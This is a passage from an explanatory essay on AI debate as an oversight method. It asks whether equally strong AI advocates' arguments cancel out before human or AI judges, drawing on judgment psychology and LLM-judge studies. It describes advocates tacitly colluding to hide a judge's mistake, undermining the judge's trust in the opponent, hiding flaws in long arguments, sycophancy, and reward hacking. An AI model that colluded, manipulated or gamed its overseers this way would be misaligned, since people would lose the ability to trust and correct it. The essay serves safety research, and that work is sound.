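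Two advocates don't share an interest just because they are copies of one model. Two copies of a chess program play to beat each other, because each one's goal is for its own side to win. But if a model has acquired a goal about the world, such as people relying more on AI, both copies probably have it. Self-play training discourages a copy from going easy on its opponent, since that loses games, but it does much less to discourage a shared goal that doesn't affect who wins. None of this shows that current models have such goals.

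Designers can also create a shared interest by rewarding the wrong thing. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that debaters gain an incentive to collaborate if, for example, both earn a reward when both answers seem good. Rewarding the judge's approval is a likely source of this problem, because companies want users to enjoy their products. Suppose each advocate earns 1 for winning plus a bonus that depends on how much the judge liked the debate. Advocate A notices that the judge has made an embarrassing mistake. Pointing it out would raise A's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but would annoy the judge enough to cut each advocate's bonus by 0.1. Speaking up would therefore lower A's expected reward by 0.05, so A stays quiet, and B has even less reason to mention the mistake because it benefits from it.

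Mutual silence may be easier to sustain when advocates take turns. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that an advocate in this setting may withhold something it would like to reveal, because revealing it would prompt the others to disclose things it wants hidden. Mutual silence can't benefit both sides in a zero-sum game, where any outcome that is worse for one is better for the other.

Some shared interests help the judge, though. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI's goal is partly to make patients better and partly to sell its sponsor's drug. If the biases towards different drugs cancel out in the average of the AIs' goals, that average matches the doctor's own goal. Collina and colleagues prove that the doctor then does as well in every equilibrium as with one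 perfectly aligned AI, provided such an AI could tell the doctor the best action.

The proof rests on what would happen if one AI switched to giving ideal advice. The doctor would follow that advice, so the outcome would be the same whichever AI switched. In equilibrium, no AI would gain from switching, so the average of their goals wouldn't improve. That average is the doctor's goal, so the doctor must already be doing as well as ideal advice would allow. If the average matches the doctor's goal only to within some error, the doctor loses at most twice that error. The weights in the average needn't be equal, and the doctor doesn't have to know them.

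Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly stylised. It requires the judge to draw the right conclusions from everything the advocates say, and the advocates to find the equilibrium of a very complicated game. Still, the theorem shows that the advocates don't always have to be fully opposed. It can be enough for them to oppose each other wherever their goals differ from the judge's.

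The third verdict, deference, also fails this weaker test. Both advocates get a payoff of 0.8 from deference, so every weighted average of their payoffs is also 0.8, while at least one of the two ordinary verdicts averages 0.5 or less. No weighting can therefore represent a judge for whom deferring is the worst outcome, and adding more advocates with the same payoffs doesn't change that.

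## How judges combine opposing arguments

Even when two advocates are equally capable and want opposite things, the effects of their arguments cancel only if the judge adds them up. The best-studied alternative to this *adding rule* is the *averaging rule*, under which the judge's final view is a weighted average of the judge's starting view and the positions the advocates urge.

The averaging rule comes from information integration theory, which the psychologist Norman Anderson developed from the 1960s onwards to describe how people turn several pieces of information into one judgment. Each piece has a value, meaning the position it supports, and a weight, meaning how much it counts. The starting view has a value and a weight too. With two advocates, the rule is:

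**final view = (*w*₀ × start + *w*_A × A's position + *w*_B × B's position) / (*w*₀ + *w*_A + *w*_B)**

Suppose a judge's view lies on a scale from 0 to 100, and A argues for 100 while B argues for 0. Their cases carry equal weight. The table shows where the judge ends up.

| How the judge combines the cases | Judge who starts at 80 | Judge who starts at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds equal and opposite pushes | 80 | 10 |
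| Averages, each case weighing as much as the starting view | 60 | 37 |
| Averages, each case weighing ten times as much | 51 | 48 |
| Averages, each case weighing a hundred times as much | 50 | 50 |

The 60, for example, is (80 + 100 + 0) / 3, and the 51 is (80 + 1,000 + 0) / 21. As the advocates get stronger, the judge's starting view counts for less, and the final view approaches the midpoint between the two advocates' positions wherever the judge began. Averaging log-odds instead makes little difference. With A urging 99% and B urging 1%, the 60 becomes 61 and the 51 becomes 52.

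Cases with equal weight also move the judge by different amounts. If each case weighs as much as the starting view, A alone would move the judge from 80 to 90, and B alone would move the judge to 40, because B's position is further from 80. An averaging judge would finish at 80 only if A's case had four times the weight of B's.

### What averaging would do to a debate

A balanced debate makes an averaging judge more confident in whichever answer the judge thought less likely. That might be welcome if the judge began with a prejudice. But if such a judge began 97% sure that slavery was wrong, a debate between two very strong advocates would reduce that confidence to about 52%, even if neither advocate said anything new.

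When a judge averages opposing arguments, the effect of their merits depends on how skill changes their weights. Suppose that without any rhetorical skill, A's case would have a weight of 2 and B's a weight of 1, leaving the judge at 70. If skill multiplies both weights by ten, the judge finishes at 67, so the merits still count. If skill instead adds 10 to each weight, the judge finishes at 53, and if it adds 100, at about 50. When a judge adds arguments instead of averaging them, equal amounts of added skill cancel completely. If judges average, the merits-only reading therefore also has to assume that skill multiplies the weight of good reasons rather than adding a fixed amount to each side. Nobody has measured whether superhuman skill would multiply weights or add to them.

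As with the adding rule, giving the second speaker 10% more weight matters more when both cases are stronger. If the judge starts at 80 and each case has about as much weight as the starting view, the judge ends at 58, on A's side, even if A speaks first. If each case has ten times that weight, the judge ends at 49 when B speaks second and at 54 when A does, so the speaking order decides the verdict.

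Averaging is a sensible way to combine two independent estimates, such as two surveyors' valuations of a house. It makes much less sense when an organiser has assigned the advocates their positions. An advocate told to argue for 100 will do so whatever the truth is, so its position carries no information and judges should weigh only its reasons. Whether people manage to ignore the position is an empirical question.

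### Evidence that people average

An experiment can show whether people add or average items of information only if it varies how many items they receive. Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, points out that the two rules are equivalent when the number of items is fixed. Both then imply that changing one item has the same effect whatever the other items are. When the number varies, the adding rule implies that an item has the same effect however many others accompany it, while the averaging rule implies that its effect shrinks as the weight is divided among more items. Birnbaum reports that tests of this kind favour averaging.

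*Multiattribute judgment* (Birnbaum, 2021) reports a more recent example. In late 2020, 104 Californian students rated how likely they would be to accept various imaginary Covid vaccines. Each of the 119 descriptions gave a vaccine's price, risk, effectiveness, or some combination of these. Each attribute influenced between 86 and 88 of the students less when it appeared with the other two than when it appeared alone. If students were simply adding the effects of the attributes, only about half would be expected to show this pattern by chance.

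The students' starting impression of an unfamiliar product had a weight of 0.15, less than that of a one-line fact about its price (0.21), risk (0.27) or effectiveness (0.38). A moral conviction held for years presumably has much more weight, so an advocate would need a stronger case to outweigh it.

Jurors also seem to average in their starting view. In *An integration theory analysis of jurors' presumptions of guilt or innocence*, 80 students estimated how likely each of 18 defendants was to be guilty. The descriptions varied in the type of case, the amount of evidence and how incriminating it was. The students began by assuming innocence and averaged that assumption with the evidence.

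Under the averaging rule, evenly balanced evidence weakens the presumption of innocence. A juror who starts at a 10% probability of guilt moves to 37% or 48% (right-hand column of the table above), so the prosecution gains simply because the juror heard more evidence. A criminal court would still acquit, but a civil court, which decides on "more likely than not", would be close to its 50% threshold.

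### Good deeds and bad deeds

Averaging with fixed weights has failed experimental tests, and some of the clearest failures involve moral judgments. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, asked students how wrong it would be to do two bad things. 81 students rated 16 misdeeds separately. On a scale where lower numbers are worse, keeping a dime found in a telephone booth scored 8.79, pocketing the tip that the last customer left for the waitress scored 4.85, and poisoning a neighbour's dog scored 1.95. Another 100 students then rated 25 pairs of these deeds, and 38 more rated 64 pairs.

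When one deed in a pair was very bad, the other made less difference to the rating, and 85 of the 100 students in the first experiment showed this pattern individually. Both adding and fixed-weight averaging imply instead that replacing one deed changes the rating by the same amount whatever the other deed is. Students judged pairs of very unequal deeds more harshly than the best-fitting version of either rule predicted.

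The simple rules still predicted the ratings well, with correlations of about 0.94 and 0.95. But as Birnbaum notes, almost any rule under which worse deeds lead to worse ratings would correlate highly. A formula that pulled the rating towards the worse deed cut the remaining squared error by more than half.

All 16 deeds were bad or at best trivial, so the 1972 experiments can't show whether good deeds offset bad ones. Birnbaum addressed this in a 1973 follow-up, which the 2021 paper summarises. He found that good deeds only partly offset a very bad one. Someone who has killed their mother without justification is still judged immoral after donating a kidney to a child. Further good deeds raise the rating, but only towards a ceiling.

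The ceiling is a problem even for versions of averaging in which a deed's weight can depend on how bad it is. Suppose a terrible deed has a value of 0 and a weight of 10, while each good deed has a value of 90 and a weight of 1. After 90 good deeds the average is 81, and it keeps approaching 90 as more are added. Enough good deeds should therefore make the effect of the terrible deed negligible, however heavily people weight it. This didn't happen in the experiments, which Birnbaum took as evidence against these versions of averaging too.

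The 1974 study found the same pattern in ratings of personality. Three groups of 100 students rated how much they would like people described by two adjectives, and in each group 88% or 89% gave the second adjective less influence when the first was unpleasant. To check that this wasn't a quirk of how people use rating scales, Birnbaum had students in a later experiment compare pairs of imaginary people directly. Even the order in which they ranked the differences was inconsistent with adding.

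Some combinations even reversed an adjective's effect. Students generally preferred self-confident people to shy ones, but they liked a self-confident and malicious person less than a shy and malicious one, perhaps because the confident one seems more likely to act on the malice. Arguments can interact in this way too. The claim that a policy would be very effective helps its supporters, but it can hurt them once the other side shows that the policy's goal is bad.

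Birnbaum's preferred model moves some weight from the best item in a set to the worst. In the vaccine study, the weight moved was 0.21. As an illustration, suppose a judge considers one point worth 100 and another worth 0. With equal weights, the judgment would be 50, but moving 0.21 of the weight to the lower point reduces it to 29.

In a moral debate, this would favour the advocate who can argue that the other side's answer involves a grave wrong. In the happy-lives debate, the critic can argue that creating people without their consent wrongs them, whereas nobody exists to complain if the lives are never created. The arguments of two equally skilled advocates would therefore not cancel out, because the same side would have the advantage in every debate on the question.

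It's debatable whether this is a mistake. Many people believe, on reflection, that no number of kind acts makes up for a murder, and a ceiling is part of the moral view they want the judge to apply. The extra weight may also depend on the judge's role. Birnbaum reports that people who judge as buyers, deciding whether to accept something, tend to give extra weight to its worst feature, while people who judge as sellers can give extra weight to its best. If the same holds for arguments, a judge asked "should we allow this?" could reach a different verdict from one asked "should we give this up?" after an identical debate.

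People also differ in the rule they use to combine information. Forsyth (1985), in *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, had subjects judge someone who kept or broke a moral norm, with results that were mildly or extremely good or bad. An averaging rule with unequal weights described the judgments of two types of idealists, those who believe in universal moral rules and those who judge case by case. When the results were extremely bad, these subjects gave the person less credit for having kept the norm. Two advocates who are equally persuasive to one judge might therefore not be equally persuasive to a judge with a different moral outlook.

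All of these experiments concern deeds, people or products. An argument against an answer differs somewhat from a bad deed on someone's record because the other advocate can rebut it, so the size of the effect in debates remains a guess.

### The order in which cases arrive

Neither simple rule accounts for order, though an averaging rule can do so by giving more weight to one position in the sequence. Order affects moral judgments even among people with professional training. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. The cases raised familiar questions, such as whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Order affected the philosophers about as much as the other two groups.

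The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This matters more for a debate than a shift on a single case, because a judge who has just adopted a principle may apply it to everything that follows. In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the order effects, and they were no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue.

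These were sequences of cases, not opposing arguments, so they don't show whether the first or second advocate has the advantage. But they suggest that an advocate could gain by choosing which example the judge considers first, and that picking an expert judge wouldn't prevent this.

The effect of order can depend on which accusation is more serious. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. People who judged a lesser wrong first readily condemned the worse one more strongly, but those who judged the worse wrong first often condemned the lesser one just as much. Suppose one side's answer involves breaking a promise and the other's involves letting someone be assaulted. A judge who considers the assault first sees a smaller gap between the two wrongs than one who considers the broken promise first, which helps the side that would let the assault happen.

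Even considering two cases together, in no particular order, can change how people judge. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found that people who judged two moral dilemmas jointly abandoned the principle that intentions matter. They adopted either utilitarianism, which favoured acting in both dilemmas, or a rule against harmful action, which favoured acting in neither. An advocate who introduces a comparison case may therefore change the standard the judge applies to every argument, including those already heard.

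Asking the judge for a single rating at the end of a debate is an easy precaution that may reduce order effects. Qiao and Lagnado varied the order of evidence in a legal judgment task with 159 people. Those who gave a rating after each piece of evidence were influenced more by the later pieces, while those who gave one rating at the end showed no order effect. Debate organisers who poll the judge after every speech, perhaps to see which arguments work, may therefore be giving later speeches extra influence.

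### Uneven scrutiny

Judges may also examine an argument harder when they dislike its conclusion. In the classic experiment, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Everyone read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the studies' methods between participants, so that neither conclusion always came with the better research. Students found the study that agreed with them more convincing and saw more flaws in the other. At the end, they said that they held their original view more strongly than before. (They were describing their own change of mind, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of ratings taken before and after.)

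Averaging draws the judge towards the midpoint, while uneven scrutiny keeps them near their starting view or drives them further from the midpoint. These effects can balance. In the first example, a judge who starts at 80 and gives the unwelcome case a quarter of the weight of the welcome one ends at 80. The judge has averaged the cases after discounting the one they dislike, but the result looks as if the arguments had cancelled out.

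Mock jurors show a related tendency, which psychologists call a coherence shift. Even when both sides have a compelling case, jurors often end up confident because they reinterpret individual pieces of evidence to fit the verdict they are leaning towards. This can turn a small early lead into a large one. Such jurors would not stay undecided after a perfectly balanced debate, and their verdict could depend on something as minor as which argument first caught their attention.

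### AI judges

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how AI judges handle opposing arguments in difficult legal cases. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty AI judges, made up of various models on various settings, each read one argument per side and named a winner.

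The quality of the advocate affected every judge's decisions. The strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, GPT-4o, between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, the merits of the cases can't explain this difference.

Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the debates between those two advocates, and the winner changed in 11% to 58% of the debates. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since a model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Suttle and Lillis argue that order also matters, because the judges were fairly consistent when they decided the cases without any arguments. The evidence for this is less clear for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, on its higher reasoning setting, gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs of a judge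 like that would disagree in 8% to 15% of cases, so a change in 11% of debates might have nothing to do with order. The evidence is stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On its higher setting, it gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which implies disagreement in 3% to 6% of cases, but reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts.

A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the speakers does not necessarily favour one position overall. GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting changed its verdict in 58% of the debates but chose the first party 51% of the time, so it must have favoured the first party in some debates and the second in others. Mistral Small changed its verdict in only 35% of the debates, but it chose the first party just 35% of the time, so its errors consistently helped the second. Seven of the 20 judges had a statistically significant preference for one position, five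 for the second party and two for the first.

Opposing advocates can seem to cancel out simply because the judge can't tell which one argued better. GPT-5-nano on its lowest setting was the judge least affected by the difference between the strongest and weakest advocates. But when Suttle and Lillis showed it only an argument against its initial decision, it switched sides 82% of the time. Magistral and Mistral Small, two other small models that were hard to sway in two-sided debates, switched 86% and 75% of the time. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI switched only 7% to 19% of the time. The small models seem to have found every argument convincing, which left them with little basis for choosing between opposing ones. The advocates' skill made little difference to these judges mostly because their verdicts were close to random.

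The Claude models also switched their decisions more often when the prompt included their own earlier decision before the opposing argument (55% to 88% of the time, compared with 11% to 44% without it). Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with the user. A two-sided debate largely removes this problem because there is no single user position to agree with.

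### AI judges on moral questions

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether equally good arguments leave an AI judge undecided on questions without an agreed answer. It used about 900 such questions, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. Five models, now fairly old, answered the questions directly, judged pairs of written answers, and judged debates between two copies of the same model. They could always declare the matter debatable or call a tie.

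Models were generally most neutral when they answered directly. They called far fewer ties when they compared two answers, but judges that scored each answer separately more often gave two well-written answers the same mark. In debates, neutrality also fell on nearly every kind of question, including moral dilemmas, where judges often reasoned in a utilitarian way, for example by favouring the option that saved more lives.

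The adding formula would produce roughly this result if the opposing arguments cancelled and a slight initial leaning decided the verdict. But the result is a problem for the return-to-baseline reading. If a model answers that a question is debatable when asked directly but takes a side when asked to judge, it has no single baseline to return to.

Radharapu and colleagues also found that changing the debaters made little difference, and concluded that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. But their main measure was how often judges called a tie, and a judge could call the same number of ties with every pair of debaters while favouring different sides. The result is therefore better evidence of a stable willingness to take sides than of a stable opinion. It also seems to conflict with the legal study, where the advocate's identity affected every judge.

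Newer models remain sensitive to order on moral questions. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for advice on one of 200 dilemmas and mentions a consideration on each side. The four models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Changing which consideration came first altered the judgment in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Putting both in one message instead of two altered it in 10% to 24%. These effects occurred without a persuader, when both considerations were stated plainly.

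When the user said what they thought they should do, the models' judgments shifted towards that view by up to 6.5% on average. Their stated reasons shifted too. Irrelevant remarks about the weather had no such effect. The shift in judgments is smaller than the effect of order, but it is always towards the user's view. A superhuman advocate that learned what the person running the debate believed could try to work that belief into its argument.

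### What more judges can average out

Adding more judges can reduce random errors. If nine judges each have an independent 20% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, the majority verdict is wrong only about 2% of the time. But this depends on the errors being independent, and nine copies of an AI judge that read the same debate in the same order may all make the same mistake. If some copies read it in the other order and the verdicts split by reading order, the organisers at least know that the arguments didn't settle the matter.

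Swapping the order also evens out a consistent preference for one speaker, like Mistral Small's. It can even out an advantage that depends on which wrong the judge considers first, provided the organisers control when each accusation appears as well as who speaks first.

Adding more judges would not help if they all deviated from summing the arguments, and did so in the same direction. Nine averaging judges who all start at 80 would drift towards 50, so the answer they first thought less likely would gain every time. Giving extra weight to the gravest accusation would help the side that can make one, whatever the order of the arguments or the number of judges. The effect of uneven scrutiny would depend on the judges' starting opinions. A panel with evenly mixed opinions might balance it out, but if nearly everyone starts on the same side, as people do about slavery, it would protect the popular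 answer whether or not that answer was right.

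## Whether a judge can still hear the reply to a superhuman argument

Whether a judge adds up arguments or averages them, two equally strong cases can balance only if the judge gives the second case as much weight as it would have had if heard first. The first speaker can prevent this by changing whom the judge trusts or what the judge is willing to consider. The order of the speeches then decides the outcome, even if the advocates are equally strong.

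Suppose A and B can each move the judge by 4 in log-odds, and the merits favour A by 0.5. A speaks first, gaining the full 4 points and lowering the judge's trust in B so much that B's reply has only a quarter of its usual effect. The reply takes back 1 point, and the judge ends at 3.5, or 97% confident in A's answer. If B speaks first and does the same to A, the judge ends at −2.5, or 8% confident in A's answer. If neither had changed the judge's trust in the other, the judge would end at 62% in either order.

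Making both advocates stronger widens the gap. With pushes of 40, the judge becomes practically certain of whichever answer came first. B could restore the balance by arguing four times as strongly as A, but then the two would no longer be equally matched, and if the judge has stopped listening altogether, B can't restore it at any strength. Unlike an ordinary order effect, this one depends on the first speaker's skill, so it could grow as AI improves.

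Changing the judge's trust is sometimes legitimate. If A proves that B invented a source, the judge should trust B less from then on. In the climate experiments, a warning about misinformation weakened a misleading message that came after it, as intended. A rule against affecting the judge's trust would forbid some of the most useful things an advocate can do.

A rule against false statements wouldn't prevent the problem either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* presents a mathematical model in which a debater can win with accurate claims chosen to also carry information about an unrelated matter. The slant in each round is too small to make the debater lose, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The model measures what the transcript conveys, not what a person comes to believe. Still, an advocate could similarly choose accurate claims that weaken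 the judge's trust in its opponent.

### Whether exposing manipulation is easier than carrying it out

The hopeful view is that the second advocate can repair the damage by showing the judge what the first one did. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, and Wei Dai, who often writes about AI and philosophy, discussed this in 2019 in online comments on one of Cohen's designs for a safe AI.

Dai raised the problem of an advocate who, when about to lose, accuses its opponent of manipulating the judge and tells the judge to read nothing more from that opponent. If the accusation is true, asking the opponent to reply risks further manipulation. But the accusation may itself be an attempt to manipulate the judge.

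Cohen answered that the 2018 debate proposal assumes misleading a judge is harder than exposing someone else's attempt. Cohen also suggested that after such an accusation, the judge should stop reading the accused advocate, but the accuser should get only a 25% chance of winning. An advocate with a better chance than that would have no reason to make a false accusation.

Dai pointed out that this rewards manipulation. An advocate caught manipulating the judge would still win 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for arguing honestly against an equal. Changing these odds doesn't help. To remove the incentive to manipulate between equals, the accuser's chance of winning would have to be above 50%, but then whichever advocate was behind would always gain by making a false accusation. So the judge has to work out whether the accusation is true, which means continuing to listen.

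Cohen accepted that the rule could not replace the underlying assumption. If exposing manipulation is easier, the judge can tell the accuser to make its case in the open and then punish the manipulator. Dai replied that this assumption rules out a large class of possible weaknesses in the judge, and compared them to a buffer overflow, a software bug that lets an oversized message spill into memory that controls what the computer does next. A later message explaining the attack is useless because the computer that would read it no longer works as intended.

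Dai found no argument in the 2018 paper that people lack such weaknesses, and Cohen had little to add. The paper's hypothesis is narrower: lying is harder than refuting a lie. A refutation helps only a judge who can still follow it. The comparison with software, though, explains what would happen if people had such weaknesses and is not evidence that they have them.

The same worry undermines the comparison between debate and Go. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), observed that no stone in Go can change the board so that the opponent is unable to win. He doubted that arguments put to a human, particularly moral ones, always leave the opponent able to win. Organisers could try to find and fix the judge's weaknesses beforehand, but in Steiner's view the safety would then come from those fixes, and the debate would just be an elaborate search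 for whatever the judge approves of.

### How much searching human judgment can withstand

In another comment on Ngo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gives a general reason to expect such weaknesses. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones developed among human persuaders. Yudkowsky expects it to be roughly strong enough to deal with them, but to fail against a much more powerful search for arguments that people will rate highly.

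Yudkowsky illustrates this with early web search. Counting how often a page used the word "omelet" was a good way to find omelet recipes when people wrote pages for ordinary reasons. It stopped working well once spammers learned how the ranking worked and filled unrelated pages with the word. Human approval is likewise an imperfect guide to whether an argument is sound, and a stronger persuader can search more widely for unsound arguments that people will approve of.

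Suppose a case's apparent quality is its real quality plus the judge's error, and the two vary independently on bell curves centered on zero. If they have equal variance, a case that looks 3 points better than average is, on average, really 1.5 points better. If the error has ten times the variance, a case that looks 11 points better is, on average, only 1 point better. Yudkowsky thinks searching harder tends to lead to areas where the judge's errors are larger.

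Yudkowsky has a single AI in mind, but the numbers can be extended to two. Suppose each advocate presents one case and the judge picks the one that looks better. If the judge's error has the same variance as the cases' real quality, the judge picks the better case 75% of the time. If the error's variance is ten times as large, that falls to 60%. The errors favor neither advocate on average, but they don't cancel within a single debate, so the verdict moves closer to a coin toss as they grow. The merits-only reading would therefore fail even if people had no weaknesses resembling software bugs.

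Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky's argument and takes it as a reason to develop debate. He hopes that an opponent who points out flaws will let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments, though he says he has no strong intuition about whether this hope is justified. He expects debate to fail eventually, but hopes it will work long enough to help researchers find a better method. This reasoning supports debate between moderately superhuman advocates, but gives little support to the claim that equal advocates cancel out at any strength.

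### Recognising manipulation before the judge reads it

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, is more optimistic about detection. In an online discussion with Dai, he argued that knowing how to manipulate a process is roughly the same as recognising manipulation. An AI that chooses a message to mislead someone has to predict the message's effect on that person. A defender of equal ability should be able to make the same prediction from the same message.

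This is a good argument, but it covers only detection. Christiano was imagining automated systems that check most messages before a person reads them and can warn the person or withhold the message. In a debate, the second advocate usually speaks after the judge has heard the first. It may identify exactly what its opponent did and still be unable to undo it if the judge no longer responds to correction. Christiano could therefore be right about recognising manipulation even if Dai is right about repairing its effects.

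Letting the second advocate check each message before the judge sees it would fix the timing, but an advocate trying to win has a reason to object to anything persuasive. The checker would have to be a separate AI that has no stake in the verdict and is about as capable as the advocates.

Even a neutral checker needs a way to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. Dai asked how a defender would recognise that an AI had optimised a seemingly ordinary conversation about philosophy to lead to a chosen conclusion. Christiano replied that the defender could see which conclusion each message favoured, and after a few messages would notice that the errors kept favouring the same one. But good reasons for a conclusion would show the same pattern. Christiano acknowledged this difficulty, and thought it would arise only when the right conclusion depended on something that other people knew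 and the listener and their AI did not.

Christiano compared the situation to cybersecurity, and thought that defence might not be especially hard in principle but still be too hard for civilisation to manage in practice. The cancellation claim depends on defence working in practice.

### Arguments too long to check

An advocate can also escape refutation without changing the judge. In the *obfuscated-arguments problem*, the advocate breaks a false claim into so many difficult pieces that nobody can find the one that is wrong. The judge is still willing to listen, but the opponent cannot point to a specific error.

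*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two advocates, A and B, debate whether an enormous number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no publicly known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Both advocates know that A is wrong, but B can't say which range contains a factor. Whichever range B challenges, A divides it again. In the earlier prime-counting example, Bob could always find the miscounted half because players in that version of the game had unlimited computing power.

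OpenAI's experiments with human debaters ran into the same problem. Beth Barnes reported that debaters could build misleading arguments about physics that seemed impossible to refute without examining every step. Ngo was not too discouraged, partly because the questions were counterintuitive enough to confuse people with physics doctorates and because leading physicists had not tried to refute the arguments. The debaters also couldn't settle disputes by making and testing predictions, a method Ngo credits with much of the progress of science.

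In the solution that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, B only has to say how likely each piece is to be true, rather than find the false one. A must then name a piece whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that piece.

Suppose A's argument has ten pieces, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. B can say that exactly one is false, which implies that A's conclusion is wrong, and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. If A challenges a piece, it will probably pick a true one, where B's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If A breaks that piece into ten more and hides a flaw again, B's error shrinks to about 1 point. A's reward is proportional to B's error, so A gains very little by hiding the flaw.

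Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest B can win on average against a dishonest A without needing much more computing power than A has. However, an honest A needs a *stable* argument, in which small doubts about the pieces can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and A claims that most studies do. A 1% doubt about each study can create at most a 4% doubt about that claim. But in a proof with a hundred necessary steps, a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to make the conclusion false, because exactly one step might be wrong without anyone knowing which. If A has only arguments of this kind, it loses even when it is right.

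The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. In the corrected version of July 2026, an honest A's guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. If the final round can give a reward of up to 1, the guarantee is 1/256 for an argument with three levels of pieces that is as stable as the one about the drug, which would be a faint signal for training an AI.

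The theorem also assumes that the judge's answer to a given question doesn't depend on what the advocates have said before. It therefore addresses hidden flaws but not the possibility that the first speaker has changed the judge. The design could make this assumption more realistic in practice, because the judge has to answer only one small question at the end. William S., another commenter on Ngo's post, suggested something similar for mathematical proofs, with a person checking single steps without seeing the earlier ones. A judge who never heard the first speech can't have been changed by it, but a superhuman advocate would still write the one question the judge sees.

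### Evidence from weaker persuaders

At the levels of persuasiveness researchers have tested, replies still influence judges. In the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, a second AI undid the first one's effect, though a notice helped it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so people could evidently use what they heard, though they still got more than two in five answers wrong. The paper also reports that the benefit transferred to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that rise was 1.0, so it is not evidence of an effect.

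Results for AI judges are mixed. The weaker models in that experiment didn't improve, whereas *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches the more favourable conclusion in its title. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also found a benefit, as training with debate made models less likely to earn high marks from an AI judge without doing the task well. But the judge and the model being trained had similar designs and training data, and the paper warns that a gap between humans and superhuman AI may produce different kinds of failure. It leaves for future work how to allow richer dialogue without making the judge easier to exploit.

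No study has tested people with persuasion as strong as the cancellation claim describes. The largest average shifts that Costello and colleagues measured were about 25 points out of 100. If the rating is treated as a probability, a shift of that size from 55 is a push of about 1 in log-odds. By the earlier estimate, a persuader who could talk a person into almost anything would have a push of about 18. Experiments at the lower strength can't rule out that people recover easily from a push of 1 but are unable to recover from one of 18.

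The judge's confidence may not help much in telling when that point has passed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people who were highly confident after a debate were more likely to be right. But in the example with pushes of 4, the judge ends up at least 92% confident whichever advocate speaks first, and is wrong in one of the two orders.

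## Which assumptions hold for moral questions

Anyone who calls a judge's verdict wrong assumes that some other answer is right. Philosophers disagree about what would make an answer right on a question such as whether it is wrong to create happy lives, so they also disagree about what should remain once the two sides' persuasion has cancelled out.

### If there is a moral truth

Moral realists hold that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If so, the merits-only reading has a clear meaning, because the merits are whatever really supports the true answer. A persuader can lead the judge away from the truth but can't change it, so a better debate could still bring the judge back.

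Realism doesn't imply that the truth helps the advocate who argues for it. In the court model, φ measures that help and must be above ½ for the right side to benefit. A moral truth might not sway human judges, or might be so unwelcome that arguing for it is a handicap. For factual questions, researchers can test whether the truth helps by comparing how the same debater does on the right side and on the wrong one. They can't do this for the happy-lives question without already knowing which side is right.

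They could try it on moral questions that most people regard as settled. If two evenly matched advocates debated slavery before judges who had grown up accepting it, and most of those judges turned against it, that would be encouraging. But the result might not carry over to questions that are still open, which are the ones people would want a debate for.

Agreement between people who started with very different views would be another kind of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes philosophers, including David Brink, who think careful reflection can provide evidence of objective moral truth. Agreement is weaker evidence if everyone has listened to the same two advocates, since it may come from a premise that both advocates relied on.

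### If the right answer is what someone would endorse

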